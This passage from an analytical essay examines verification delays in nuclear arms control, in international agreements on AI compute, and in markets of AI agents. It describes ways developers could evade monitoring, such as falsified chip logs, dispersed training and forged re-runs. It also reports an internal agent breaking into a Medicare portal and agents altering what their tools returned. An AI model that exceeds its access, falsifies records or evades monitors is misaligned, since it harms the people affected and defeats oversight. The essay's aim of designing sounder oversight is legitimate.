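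Some states have nevertheless accepted intrusive inspections, usually after negotiators found ways to limit what inspectors could learn. In the first round of the INF talks, the United States demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. In the second round, negotiators settled on inspections of listed sites and a sensor at the factory gate that showed whether a missile was of the banned type without exposing the design of permitted ones. Under New START, hosts could cover the warheads so inspectors could count them without seeing their shape. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets hosts shroud equipment and lock away papers during a challenge inspection.

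These examples suggest that the trade-off depends heavily on how inspections work. It may also be less severe than it appears. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, and that inspections would hardly change the balance of power. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials said about security risks, so they may sometimes treat an excuse as the real reason for opposing inspections.

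New START shows that a state can come to reject inspections it once accepted. When Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, he complained that the West was demanding access to Russian nuclear sites after helping Ukraine attack bomber bases. A host at war has more to fear from inspectors, as the theory implies. But Russia also wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine, and refusing inspections gave it something to bargain with. The public record does not show which motive mattered more.

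Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if monitoring were perfect and revealed nothing beyond whether the other state was complying, an agreement would be possible however long the inspecting state took to respond. A violation would leave the inspecting state no worse off than if it had never signed, because without the agreement it would have faced the same weapons programme and responded just as slowly. This assumes that signing does not weaken a state's ability to respond, but a state that has dismantled its missiles and closed the production line will take longer to catch up than one that never stopped.

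### Pooling, graduated responses and hedges

The United States reviews compliance yearly, broadly in line with the theory of noisy reports. As a condition of approving New START, the Senate required a compliance report by 31 January each year. Small or doubtful excesses over the treaty's limits, like the possible one in 2024, went into the record without ending the agreement. However, no treaty set in advance how much evidence would trigger a punishment, so Russia was not deterred by a review rule.

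The INF investigation combined different kinds of evidence instead of collecting many similar reports. Neither series of Russian tests was strong evidence of a violation by itself, but the link between them was, so a rule that only counted suspicious launches would have missed the violation.

The United States deliberately responded to Russia's suspension of New START in stages. In March 2023, it withheld its twice-yearly data but kept sending notices of changes. In May, it published its overall totals anyway. It stopped the notices on 1 June, when the State Department restated the US commitment to the treaty in *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). American officials described each measure as proportionate and reversible, so Russia could have regained what the United States had withheld by returning to compliance.

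Small, reversible steps do limited harm if an accusation is mistaken. They were also the only moderate punishment within the treaty, because exceeding the warhead limit would have ended what the United States was trying to save. But they failed to bring Russia back. Russia had already shown that it could do without American data, and each step left both sides with less information. Disputes that did not involve withheld information went better. When Russia complained that it could not be sure that converted American launchers were unusable for nuclear weapons, the two sides discussed it in the joint commission and inspections continued (Federation of American Scientists, *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*).

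Both countries could afford slow and uncertain responses because they had hedges, meaning reserves that would let them recover from a violation discovered late. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how quickly the United States could deploy stored warheads:

| Where the warheads would go | Realistic increase | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers | Up to about 800 | Days or weeks for those already at bomber bases |
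| Submarines | 400–500 | Many months |
| Land-based missiles | Up to 400 | Several years for the part that requires refilling empty silos |

Russia could add a similar number, and at the maximum the two arsenals would nearly double. A few hidden warheads on five missiles are worth very little compared with these reserves. Under the condition d ≥ 1 − π/W, a 10% chance of timely detection deters a patient state if successful cheating is worth at most about a tenth more than compliance. The ten yearly warhead counts could therefore be adequate even though they would probably miss a small violation. Coe and Vaynman similarly observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a ban, because a few secret weapons matter less to a state with a hundred of its own.

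Weapons that a country holds in reserve in case the other side breaks out of a treaty also make it easier for that country to break out itself. New START limited each side to 800 launchers, deployed or not, so neither could build up a large reserve of them, but it did not limit stored warheads. While inspections and data exchanges continued, each side could see whether the other was loading more warheads onto its missiles. Without them, planners in both countries have more reason to assume the worst and load their own stored warheads first.

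### Where theory and practice diverge

A government's aims can change between a violation and the response to it, whereas models of repeated games usually treat a player's aims as fixed. The Obama administration wanted Russia to return to compliance with the INF Treaty, and the Trump administration at first said the same. In October 2018, President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw, citing both Russia's violation and China, which had never been a party and had many missiles of the banned kind. The withdrawal looked like a punishment for Russia, but it was partly a new judgement about whether the treaty was still worth having. In 2008, a Russian government trying to predict the response would have had to guess the aims of presidents not yet elected.

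The punishments also hurt the side that imposed them. The injured party loses nothing by playing Grim once the offender defects for good, but Russia's violation was only partial. In early 2017, James Mattis, the incoming defence secretary, said the missile gave Russia no significant military advantage, and several analysts warned that leaving arms control agreements would remove all limits on Russia's nuclear forces. As long as a damaged treaty was worth more to the United States than none, a threat to end it over a modest breach was hard to believe. A violator that understands this can keep each breach small enough to be tolerated. A milder penalty agreed in advance might have been more credible, but neither treaty contained one.

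With only two parties, it was easy to know whom to blame, but there was no neutral member to judge the evidence or, like Kinateder's prompt observer, to respond on its own. The theory is also hard to test on a single 15-year treaty, because the effect of the monitoring rules cannot be separated from the effects of the war in Ukraine, the pandemic and changes of leadership.

Finally, states deal with each other on several issues at once. Russia stopped cooperating on New START mainly because of American support for Ukraine, and China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan. Linking disputes can strengthen deterrence, since a violator has more to lose, but it also exposes a working agreement to disputes unrelated to compliance. In September 2026, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks on replacing New START should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026,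 *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). By 20 November, Russia's deputy foreign minister still saw no basis for early talks with the United States and China, according to RT's *Рябков* (2026).

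## Verifying what AI developers do

A data centre looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so inspectors checking an agreement about AI development need to find out what the chips have computed. They also need to find out whether the developer has undisclosed chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how governments could do this even against a state determined to cheat. It focuses on large-scale computing, meaning work that keeps thousands of high-end AI chips busy for several months.

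Training on this scale takes so long that inspectors may find a breach before the developer benefits from it. If an oversized run needs four months, but is reported after one month and stopped a month later, it would be only half finished.

### What inspectors have to check

In the scheme that Baker and colleagues describe, developers confidentially declare which large groups of chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors then have four questions to answer:

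- Is the declaration accurate, or did the developer train a different model from the one it describes?
- Does the declared work comply with the rules? A developer might declare a model truthfully and hope nobody notices that it skipped a required safety test.
- Has the developer also used its declared chips for work that it did not declare?
- Does it have large groups of chips that it did not declare at all?

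A violator needs to get past only one of these checks, as Iraq did when it worked at undeclared sites. If inspectors would catch 90% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, the violator will build a hidden data centre, and the chance of detection is about 20%. It could also split undeclared work between a known site and a hidden one, keeping the amount at each small. Baker and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for each check to prevent this. For example, if the agreement forbids undeclared work on 2,000 chips, inspectors could act if they found 1,000 chips being used this way at either site.

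A model's properties are the hardest to check, because someone must first decide which test results would show that the model is safe. Even perfect evidence that a developer kept to a computing limit does not show that the limit prevents dangerous models.

### Six layers of monitoring

Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six largely independent "layers". Each could in principle be enough to answer all four questions if fully developed.

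| Layer | What it observes | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The code and data that a chip uses | Partial versions on sale, probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Needs new devices and methods of analysis |
| Analog sensors, with re-running of work | Power use and other physical signs, plus samples of declared work | Needs sensors, trusted computers and better tests |
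| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Could start soon |
| Interviews | What employees reveal under questioning | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, human sources and hacked computers | In use for other purposes |

Their analysis of the layers gives no detection times, so the lags below are inferences from how each method would work.

**Security features in chips.** A chip with "secure boot" runs only approved system software. That software could make the chip sign a record of every job, showing which code and data produced a model. A second feature, Confidential Computing, lets inspectors test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Signed records could arrive within hours, but inspectors would also have to examine a random sample of chips for tampering. A developer that found a way to falsify the records might go undetected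 until then.

Errors would come mainly from poor security. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. The UK's AI Security Institute has used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, but a test between cooperative partners does not show that the technology would withstand a hostile state. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in a chip they have already made, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

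Chips could also be designed to stop working unless inspectors regularly renew their licences. If licences lasted a month, a hidden data centre would stop within a month, even if nobody had found it. This would remove the response lag as well, but it requires chips that the owner cannot tamper with.

**Network taps** would copy a random sample of the data that chips or servers exchange, and analysts would check whether it matched the work the developer had declared. If they did this continuously, they might detect an undeclared training run within days. Taps placed further from the chips would capture only part of the traffic, while tapping every connection would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware. Analysts could not check encrypted traffic unless the developer shared the key.

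**Analog sensors.** Sensors could record the chips' power use, temperature and electromagnetic signals. If a data centre uses much more power than its declared work needs, it may also be doing undeclared work. The readings are immediate but imprecise. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and the sensors cannot detect a difference of less than 5%. The developer could then use nearly 5,000 chips for an undeclared model, enough to count as large-scale computing.

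Sensors cannot tell whether the declared work is genuine, so inspectors would also repeat random pieces of it on computers that both sides trust. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 segments and falsifies 50 of them. Re-running a random 5% of segments gives a 92% chance of including at least one false segment. If the developer falsifies only five, the chance is about 23%. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every false segment they repeat. However, developers might be able to forge results that pass the test, and researchers have only partial defences against this.

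The lag depends on how much trusted computing power the inspectors have. If the trusted computers are a twentieth as powerful as the developer's, they can re-run 5% of the work as fast as the developer produces it. If they are a hundredth as powerful, re-running the same share of a 90-day run takes 450 days.

Whistleblowers could expose violations, since developing a large model takes many people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, not counting most of those who build and run the data centres. If each person who knows of a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it in any year, the first report would arrive after about four months on average when 287 people know, and after about five years when only 20 carefully chosen people do.

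For the developer with a discount rate of 0.32 a year, the condition for random detection is q ≥ 0.32g/π. With π = 2 and g = 1, the required rate of discovery is 0.16 a year, so 20 insiders are just enough. With g = 8, the required rate is 1.28 a year, which would take about 128 insiders. A violator would try to keep the number small and choose loyal staff, so the chance of discovery per insider would probably also fall. Rewards, anonymous reporting and regular meetings between employees and inspectors could raise that chance. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a violation, although developers might train their AI systems to report violations too.

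**Interviews.** Inspectors could question employees separately and compare their answers. If someone gives away a violation in the next round of interviews, the lag is at most the time until that round. Some employees may lie convincingly, and honest ones may contradict one another by mistake. Better lie detectors would help, but governments could abuse them, so Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them.

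National intelligence agencies may uncover a violation through spies, intercepted messages and hacked computers, even if the developer refuses to cooperate. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from governments rather than through its own work. But how long this takes is unpredictable, and other parties may be unable to check the evidence. In the case of Russia's secret missile, the United States took about three years to reach a finding and then kept most of its evidence to itself.

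Satellite images, financial audits and cameras in data centres could support these six layers. None of them could replace a layer, but they make evasion harder and may force a violator to involve more people.

### Combining the layers

Several imperfect layers can produce strong evidence if their errors are independent. Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of detecting a given violation and a 5% chance of a false alarm when the developer complies. The table compares two rules for deciding whether a breach has occurred.

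| Rule | Chance of detecting a violation | Chance of a false finding | ℓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one layer raises an alarm | 98% | 26% | 3.7 |
| At least two layers raise an alarm | 89% | 3.3% | 27 |

The second rule misses more violations but gives much stronger evidence. If π = 2, g = 8 and the only punishment is to end cooperation for everyone, cooperation requires ℓ to exceed 5, so only the second rule could work. That rule may take longer, because it needs a slower source, such as a whistleblower, to support a quick sensor reading. It is also doubtful that the layers are independent when a government controls both the data centres and the people who work there.

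A single alarm can still lead to further checks. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then carry out a focused investigation, demand more intrusive monitoring, require a temporary pause of the suspect chips and finally impose partial penalties. A pause is particularly useful when a developer might soon benefit from a breach, because it stops the developer's progress on those chips while inspectors establish the facts. If the suspicion proves unfounded, the developer loses some time and the agreement remains in place.

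Inspectors may also be unsure whether to blame a company, the cloud provider that rented it the chips, or the government of the country where it operates. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring providers and governments to report violations by those they supervise. Providers and governments should usually notice a breach before international inspectors do, so a failure to report it would be evidence that they were involved.

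### What could start before the technology is ready

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, organise the problem around three goals: locating AI chips, showing that known chips are not doing a large training run, and making sure that a model test is genuine. They agree that most technical methods need years of research, but put more emphasis on physical access as a substitute. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave.

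Chips could later report their own location. A chip would answer signals from several servers around the world, and its response time would limit how far it could be from each server. A reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from within about 1,500 km, because no signal travels faster than light. The method depends on a secret key inside each chip that proves its identity. If someone extracted the key, another device could answer in the chip's place.

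Scher and Thiergart also discuss a way to limit what a violator can do before anyone notices. Inspectors could divide chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group but very slow ones to the outside. The outside connections could carry text answers to customers but would be too slow for the data that groups must exchange to train a large model together. This lowers g in the lag condition, because a developer gains less from cheating during the same lag. Inspectors would need physical access to make sure that nobody added faster connections, but they would not need to see the developer's code.

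A third approach attaches a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could compare the chip's memory with the declared work, and its enclosure could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimate that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues report that research on such devices received $4.1 million in grants in 2024. They expected a programme announced in 2025 to provide a further $2–10 million for this and related hardware.

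Scher and Thiergart think governments that accepted intrusive inspections could probably verify many agreements, even if they had to do so very soon. Baker and colleagues think technical monitoring will remain easy to circumvent until research advances, and suggest whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering as the quickest way to start. A first agreement would probably have to rely on people and physical access, with longer delays in verification than the planned technology might eventually allow.

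### Inspection schedules and the pace of AI

How much verification lag an agreement can tolerate depends partly on how quickly AI changes. The non-profit METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on mostly software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months. In March 2025, METR had estimated a doubling time of seven months for the period since 2019. The table shows how much the horizon grows at each rate during different lags.

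| Lag | Growth at 7 months per doubling | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |

The year between inspections therefore spans about 3.3 doublings at the current rate, compared with 1.7 at the earlier one. By the end of that year, a developer's models may be able to do tasks ten times as long as at the last visit. Inspectors would have to come about every six months to limit growth between visits to the factor of 3.3 that yearly inspections used to allow.

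If the doubling time stayed at 3.6 months, a one-year lag would always span the same number of doublings. It could still do more harm each year if the gain from cheating grew faster than the value of cooperation. Suppose the developer with a discount rate of 0.32 earns π = 2 a year from cooperation, and the temptation gain g starts at 1 but doubles every year. At first, the response has to come within about 25 months to deter a breach, compared with almost three and a half years if g stayed at 1. The limit falls to about 18 months after one year and just under 12 after two. A 15-month lag would therefore deter cheating at first but no longer do so by the third year.

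Time horizons do not measure how fast g grows. If stronger models made a shared safety agreement more valuable, so that the value of cooperation grew as fast as g, the ratio π/g would stay the same and the limit would not shrink. Much also depends on whether a better model gives its owner a lasting lead, which a test of software tasks cannot show.

Nobody can convert a doubling time into a breakout time. A violator may need more chips, electricity and people, and must turn its model into an economic or military advantage before the others catch up. The trend also reflects progress by the whole industry, including growth in computing power, so it does not show how far ahead one developer would get by secretly exceeding a ceiling. An effective ceiling might also slow the trend.

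The measurements also have limits. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that changes to the method moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, an error that large would shift the date on which a model reached a given horizon by about four months either way. For an earlier version of its tests, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest.

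Equal growth in an AI's time horizon does not always mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Progress on checkable tasks may also overstate progress on other tasks. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's data with figures on work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

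These criticisms make it unwise to base an inspection schedule on METR's chart alone, but they do little to support a fixed yearly one. Even at half the current rate of doubling, the horizon would more than triple between yearly visits. Progress could also speed up further, since METR found in a separate study that AI might already be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. A better agreement would let inspectors visit more often when tests show rapid progress or when a developer's computing power grows.

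### How late the news was in 2026

An incident in Australia shows how long information about an AI developer can take to reach a government. On 19 June 2026, an agent that OpenAI used internally was researching medical spending when it broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and messages that the government published.

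| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 |
| Internal record until an email to the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| Email until the prime minister's office learned of it | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the breach only in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It then emailed the agency's inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. Staff did not confirm the weakness until 15 September. More than half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and most of the remaining days passed before it told anyone in Australia.

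OpenAI said that the breach was unintentional and that it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. The case therefore provides little evidence about how long a deliberate violation would stay hidden, although a developer trying to conceal one would be unlikely to disclose it by email. It also shows that a developer may not know what its own agents have done. If an agreement covers the conduct of agents, developers need prompt internal monitoring before they can make truthful declarations.

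The Australian government plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly" or for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). An official review recommended that the government consider mandatory, "time-bound" reporting of misaligned behaviour and incidents involving agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). The recommendation does not specify a deadline.

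AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws on advanced AI passed by the US states of California, New York and Illinois, all of which deal with incident reporting. California's 2025 law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. New York's gives them 72 hours. Such deadlines shorten only the second stage of the delay, after discovery. If a 72-hour rule had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the total delay would have fallen from 92 days to 66.

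A deadline that starts at discovery can discourage a company from looking for incidents, because whatever it finds may lead to penalties. A regulator could counter this by also punishing late discovery, or by being more lenient with companies that report their own incidents. Independent checks help too, because a company then cannot avoid the consequences by remaining ignorant.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee in the House, including one with rules on incident reporting and outside audits, but none had reached a vote of the full House. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer or revised proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills. All would create a regulator that evaluates advanced models and can block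 dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, which would remove the verification lag for releases. But this requirement would not by itself have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent was internal.

For now, federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. On 3 December, the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

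The auditors are thus due to start about a month before the companies have agreed on minimum standards. A deadline for hiring an auditor also does not determine when the auditor must report, to whom, or what happens if the report is bad. The accord is not binding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). In a September letter to the Senate, a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had argued that voluntary transparency reaches only as far as companies allow, and that audits must be mandatory and independent. Voluntary audits can still support cooperation if each company would lose something by refusing. This requires the other companies to learn promptly when an auditor is refused access or finds a serious problem.

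### Leaked secrets

Monitoring could expose the methods behind a model and its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how this concern limits an audit. Anthropic gave METR a great deal of access but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers.

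METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing evidence. This compromise works for readers who trust METR. But a rival developer cannot examine the evidence, and may doubt METR's judgement where the evidence has several plausible interpretations, as METR said much of it did.

The technical reply is to let a lot of information into a secure computer but very little out. If the computer reports only a pass or a fail each week, it releases at most 52 bits a year. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, take up 8 trillion bits, so nobody could smuggle them out through the results. An AI auditor could also examine the model in detail, and inspectors could then erase the auditor's memory, which they cannot do with a human.

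These methods need hardware that both sides trust, and current chips may not be secure enough, so early agreements will probably have to rely on less sensitive information. The location of a data centre, for example, reveals much less than the code running inside it, and the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their missile bases were.

### Abuse of monitoring power

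An inspecting body that can see every large training run gains valuable information about the whole industry. If it can also switch off chips, it could use this power against a political opponent or a commercial rival. Devices that developers must install in their data centres might contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage.

Baker and colleagues propose limiting inspections to very large groups of chips, to exempt ordinary users and small companies. Both sides could examine the design of every device and take random samples apart. Switching chips off could require permission from several parties, or the developer could issue its own licences while inspectors only watched.

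Each safeguard slows the response. If five governments must approve a shutdown, a single ally of the violator can delay it, much as members of the IAEA's Board delayed the report on Iran. A compromise would let inspectors order a short pause by themselves but require wider approval to extend it. They could then respond quickly to a dangerous training run without gaining lasting control over a developer's chips.

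### Small and dispersed computing

Developers can increasingly train one model across several data centres. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each might together carry out a training run that the agreement forbids, even if each looks too small to matter. Monitoring smaller sites would give inspectors more places to visit and intrude on more businesses.

The main reply is to track the chips instead of searching for buildings. Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each chip at the factory and later check whether a random sample of chips are where their owners say they are. This works less well for chips sold before tracking began. If inspectors could account for 99% of two million chips, the missing 20,000 would be enough to fill four sites with 5,000 each.

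Slow connections between groups of chips would make dispersed training harder, and a large secret network would probably involve many people who might report it. But neither helps much against a small project that needs only a few hundred chips. Baker and colleagues accept this gap and aim only at the largest systems. An agreement can also leave out small projects if they offer little temptation to cheat, but it would have to cover them in some other way if they could produce a decisive advantage.

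### Algorithmic progress

Better algorithms allow developers to train equally capable models with less computing power. Suppose the number of chips needed to train a given dangerous model halves every year. If the model needs 8,000 chips today, it would need only 1,000 in three years, which is below the thousands of chips that Baker and colleagues count as large-scale. Better chips would shorten this period further.

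Inspectors could lower the computing-power threshold each year, but they would have to watch more and more people. They could also test what models can do instead of relying only on how much computing power was used to train them. Testing would catch a dangerous model that was trained with little computing power if the developer declared it, but not if the developer kept it secret. Limits on chip production, or on large experiments that lead to better algorithms, could slow the problem down, but they would also considerably restrict harmless uses.

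Baker and colleagues conclude that governments probably cannot indefinitely prevent a given capability from spreading. They think monitoring should focus on the most advanced models and give society time to prepare defences before others can build models with the same capabilities. For instance, if a model could help criminals attack computer networks, defenders could use it first to find and repair weaknesses in those networks.

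This reply is persuasive as long as the threshold can move with the most advanced models. A permanent ban on one capability is weaker, because both developers know that monitoring will eventually fail. If they could predict when, that date would act like a known last round and give them a reason to cheat before it. Regularly renegotiating the limits would avoid a fixed end date, provided each side expected the next agreement to be worth keeping too.

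## Monitoring arrangements between AI agents

It is usually easier to find out what a software agent has done than what a developer has trained, because the programs that carry out the agent's actions can record them. Inspectors checking a developer may need months and special hardware. An agent may buy data for a retailer, share a computing cluster with other companies' agents, or write one part of a program that a team is building. Its partners often act for different principals, meaning the people or companies they work for. Designers of these systems can change how late and noisy reports are, how much an agent gains by cheating, what it loses when caught, and what agents know about each other.

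### Logs that nobody can rewrite

The two trading agents' relationship has a 1% chance of ending after each transaction. With π = 2, a response deters cheating if it comes within 109 transactions when g = 1, or within 22 when g = 8. At one transaction a minute, the limit is just under two hours in the first case and 22 minutes in the second. A log that both agents can check after every transaction lets them respond in time in either case.

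The agent should not keep this log itself. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's investigation of an attack by OpenAI agents on the Hugging Face platform, which found agents altering what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed. In the paper's system, the software that carries out an agent's tool calls, such as payments and emails, also records them. After each record, it computes a short fingerprint of the whole log so far, signs it and sends it to the user. Changing an old record changes the fingerprint. The software also posts fingerprints to a public ledger, by default after ten new records or 30 seconds. These steps add less than 80 milliseconds to a tool call. Such logs also establish the order of events, which the method of separate threads requires.

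Most of the remaining delay comes from people. A user has to notice the violation and file a claim, and the agent's provider then has three days to hand over the full log. If it fails, the user wins. An agent that makes one transaction a minute can make 4,320 in three days, so the user should suspend trading when filing the claim instead of waiting for the verdict. The system also assumes that the provider installed the recording software honestly, which raises the same problem as hardware verification for developers.

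*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends cancellation periods for high-value agreements, but notes that they depend on how quickly a person reacts. If an agent has resold the goods several times before a person objects, cancelling the first sale may achieve little. It also recommends that a person approve irreversible transactions in advance. This avoids the problem of late objections but slows every such transaction.

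### Fewer false alarms

Hua and colleagues tested their system on three collections of agent tasks. It raised an alarm in 63.6% of the runs that contained a violation and in 6.7% of those that did not, a likelihood ratio of about 9.5. An alarm is therefore strong evidence by the standards of the joint audits discussed earlier. But an honest agent with a thousand runs a day would still set off about 67 false alarms, so a partner that withdrew after each one could hardly trade with it.

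The partner could instead count alarms over 50 runs and respond only if there are at least ten. An honest agent averages about three alarms and reaches ten in roughly 0.2% of reviews. An agent that breaks the rules in half its runs almost always reaches ten, and one that breaks them in a fifth of its runs reaches ten about 42% of the time. A single violation hardly changes the chance of a response, so this rule suits small, frequent temptations.

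Pooling also assumes that errors are independent. In one test, a user asked an agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, but the system raised a false alarm because the address was not on its list of permitted recipients. If that user wrote to his wife every day, repeats of this one error would soon fill a whole review. Reviewers should therefore find out why an alarm keeps recurring before they count it. Hua and colleagues also had agents record permissions in a fixed format instead of ordinary text. Detection rose to 79.8%, and the false alarm rate stayed about the same, at 7.4%.

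### Splitting an exchange into small steps

Designers can also reduce what an agent gains by cheating. Suppose a seller's agent delivers $100 worth of data to a buyer's agent each month, and each side gains $20 from the trade (π = 20). If the seller delivers everything before the buyer pays, the buyer can gain $100 by not paying (g = 100), and the threshold g/(π + g) is 0.83.

Now the seller divides the data into ten batches and sends each one only after receiving payment for the previous one. The buyer never owes more than $10. Its incentive not to pay is strongest after the final batch, when the seller has no more of this month's order to withhold, but even then it pays if δ is at least 10/30.

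| Method of delivery | Largest unpaid amount | Monthly δ required |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | $100 | 0.83 |
| Ten batches, with news of each payment five batches late | $60 | 0.75 |
| Ten batches, each after the last payment | $10 | 0.33 |
| A hundred batches, each after the last payment | $1 | 0.05 |

The second row shows that small steps help only if verification keeps up with them. If the seller keeps delivering while it waits for news of payment, the buyer can collect six batches before deliveries stop. Waiting for each payment avoids this but slows the exchange.

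If the buyer and seller will never trade again, the final batch creates the usual problem of a known last round. But with a hundred batches, the seller risks less than a dollar at each step to earn $20 in total. By Friedman and Oprea's reasoning, parties that ignore very small losses may still complete the exchange.

Splitting an exchange into small steps doesn't work for goods that cannot be divided, such as a password. It also doesn't protect a buyer that discovers only months later that the data it bought were false.

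### Deposits that outlast the relationship

A seller can cover this longer risk by placing a deposit in escrow, where a third party or an automatic program holds it until the report on the seller's conduct is in. Let D be the deposit and L the time until the report. The report finds against the seller with probability q if it cheated and p if it did not. Cheating gains g now and raises the chance of losing D later from p to q, so it does not pay if

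D ≥ g × e^(iL)/(q − p).

Here i is only the interest rate, not the full discount rate r, because the seller loses its deposit even if the relationship is already over.

A short lag matters mainly because it frees the deposit sooner for the next job. With a $100 gain from cheating, an interest rate of 10% a year, a detection rate of 63.6% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%, the deposit for one job has to be about $180 if the report takes three months and $176 if it takes a day. But a seller that takes one job a day has about 90 jobs awaiting a report under the three-month lag, and could cheat on all of them. It therefore needs about $16,200 in escrow, at a cost of $1,620 a year in interest. With daily reports, the interest would be about $18 a year.

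The detection rate affects the deposit needed for every job. On customer-service tasks, ordinary logs revealed only 18% of violations, with about 2% false alarms, which would raise the three-month deposit to about $640. Better records raised detection to 60%, which would lower the deposit to $177. If detecting a violation would also end future trade worth V to the seller at that point, the deposit can be smaller by V.

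An honest seller with a $180 deposit loses about $12 per job to false alarms, so it will refuse jobs that earn less than that. In the scheme of Hua and colleagues, forfeited deposits go to the user, who could profit from false claims, so users must post a bond that they lose if their claim fails. A dishonest seller might also provoke violations in its own sessions and pay the deposit back to itself before real users can claim it. *AgentCity* (2026), which proposes a system of rules for markets of agents, sends forfeited deposits to a common treasury. This removes both incentives but leaves the victim uncompensated.

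Hua and colleagues tried out their scheme with 16 claims on a working ledger, but did not model how large deposits should be. In their example, the provider's reserve covers only ten payouts across all users. Once ten claims are pending, further violations cost the provider nothing until it adds money to the reserve.

*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes withholding an agent's fee until someone has evaluated the work, and requiring collateral before the agent handles a customer's money. Withholding the fee requires no extra capital, but it deters only violations that would gain the agent less than the fee, adjusted for the chance of detection. *AgentCity* also fines agents that prove completion of their work too late, which gives them a reason to shorten the delay before verification.

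### Reputation and cheap new identities

Unlike a reputation, a deposit can deter an agent that its partners will never recognise again. The condition δc ≥ g from the discussion of false names implies that an agent that can return under a new identity is honest only if it would lose enough by starting again, and on some open networks it would lose almost nothing.

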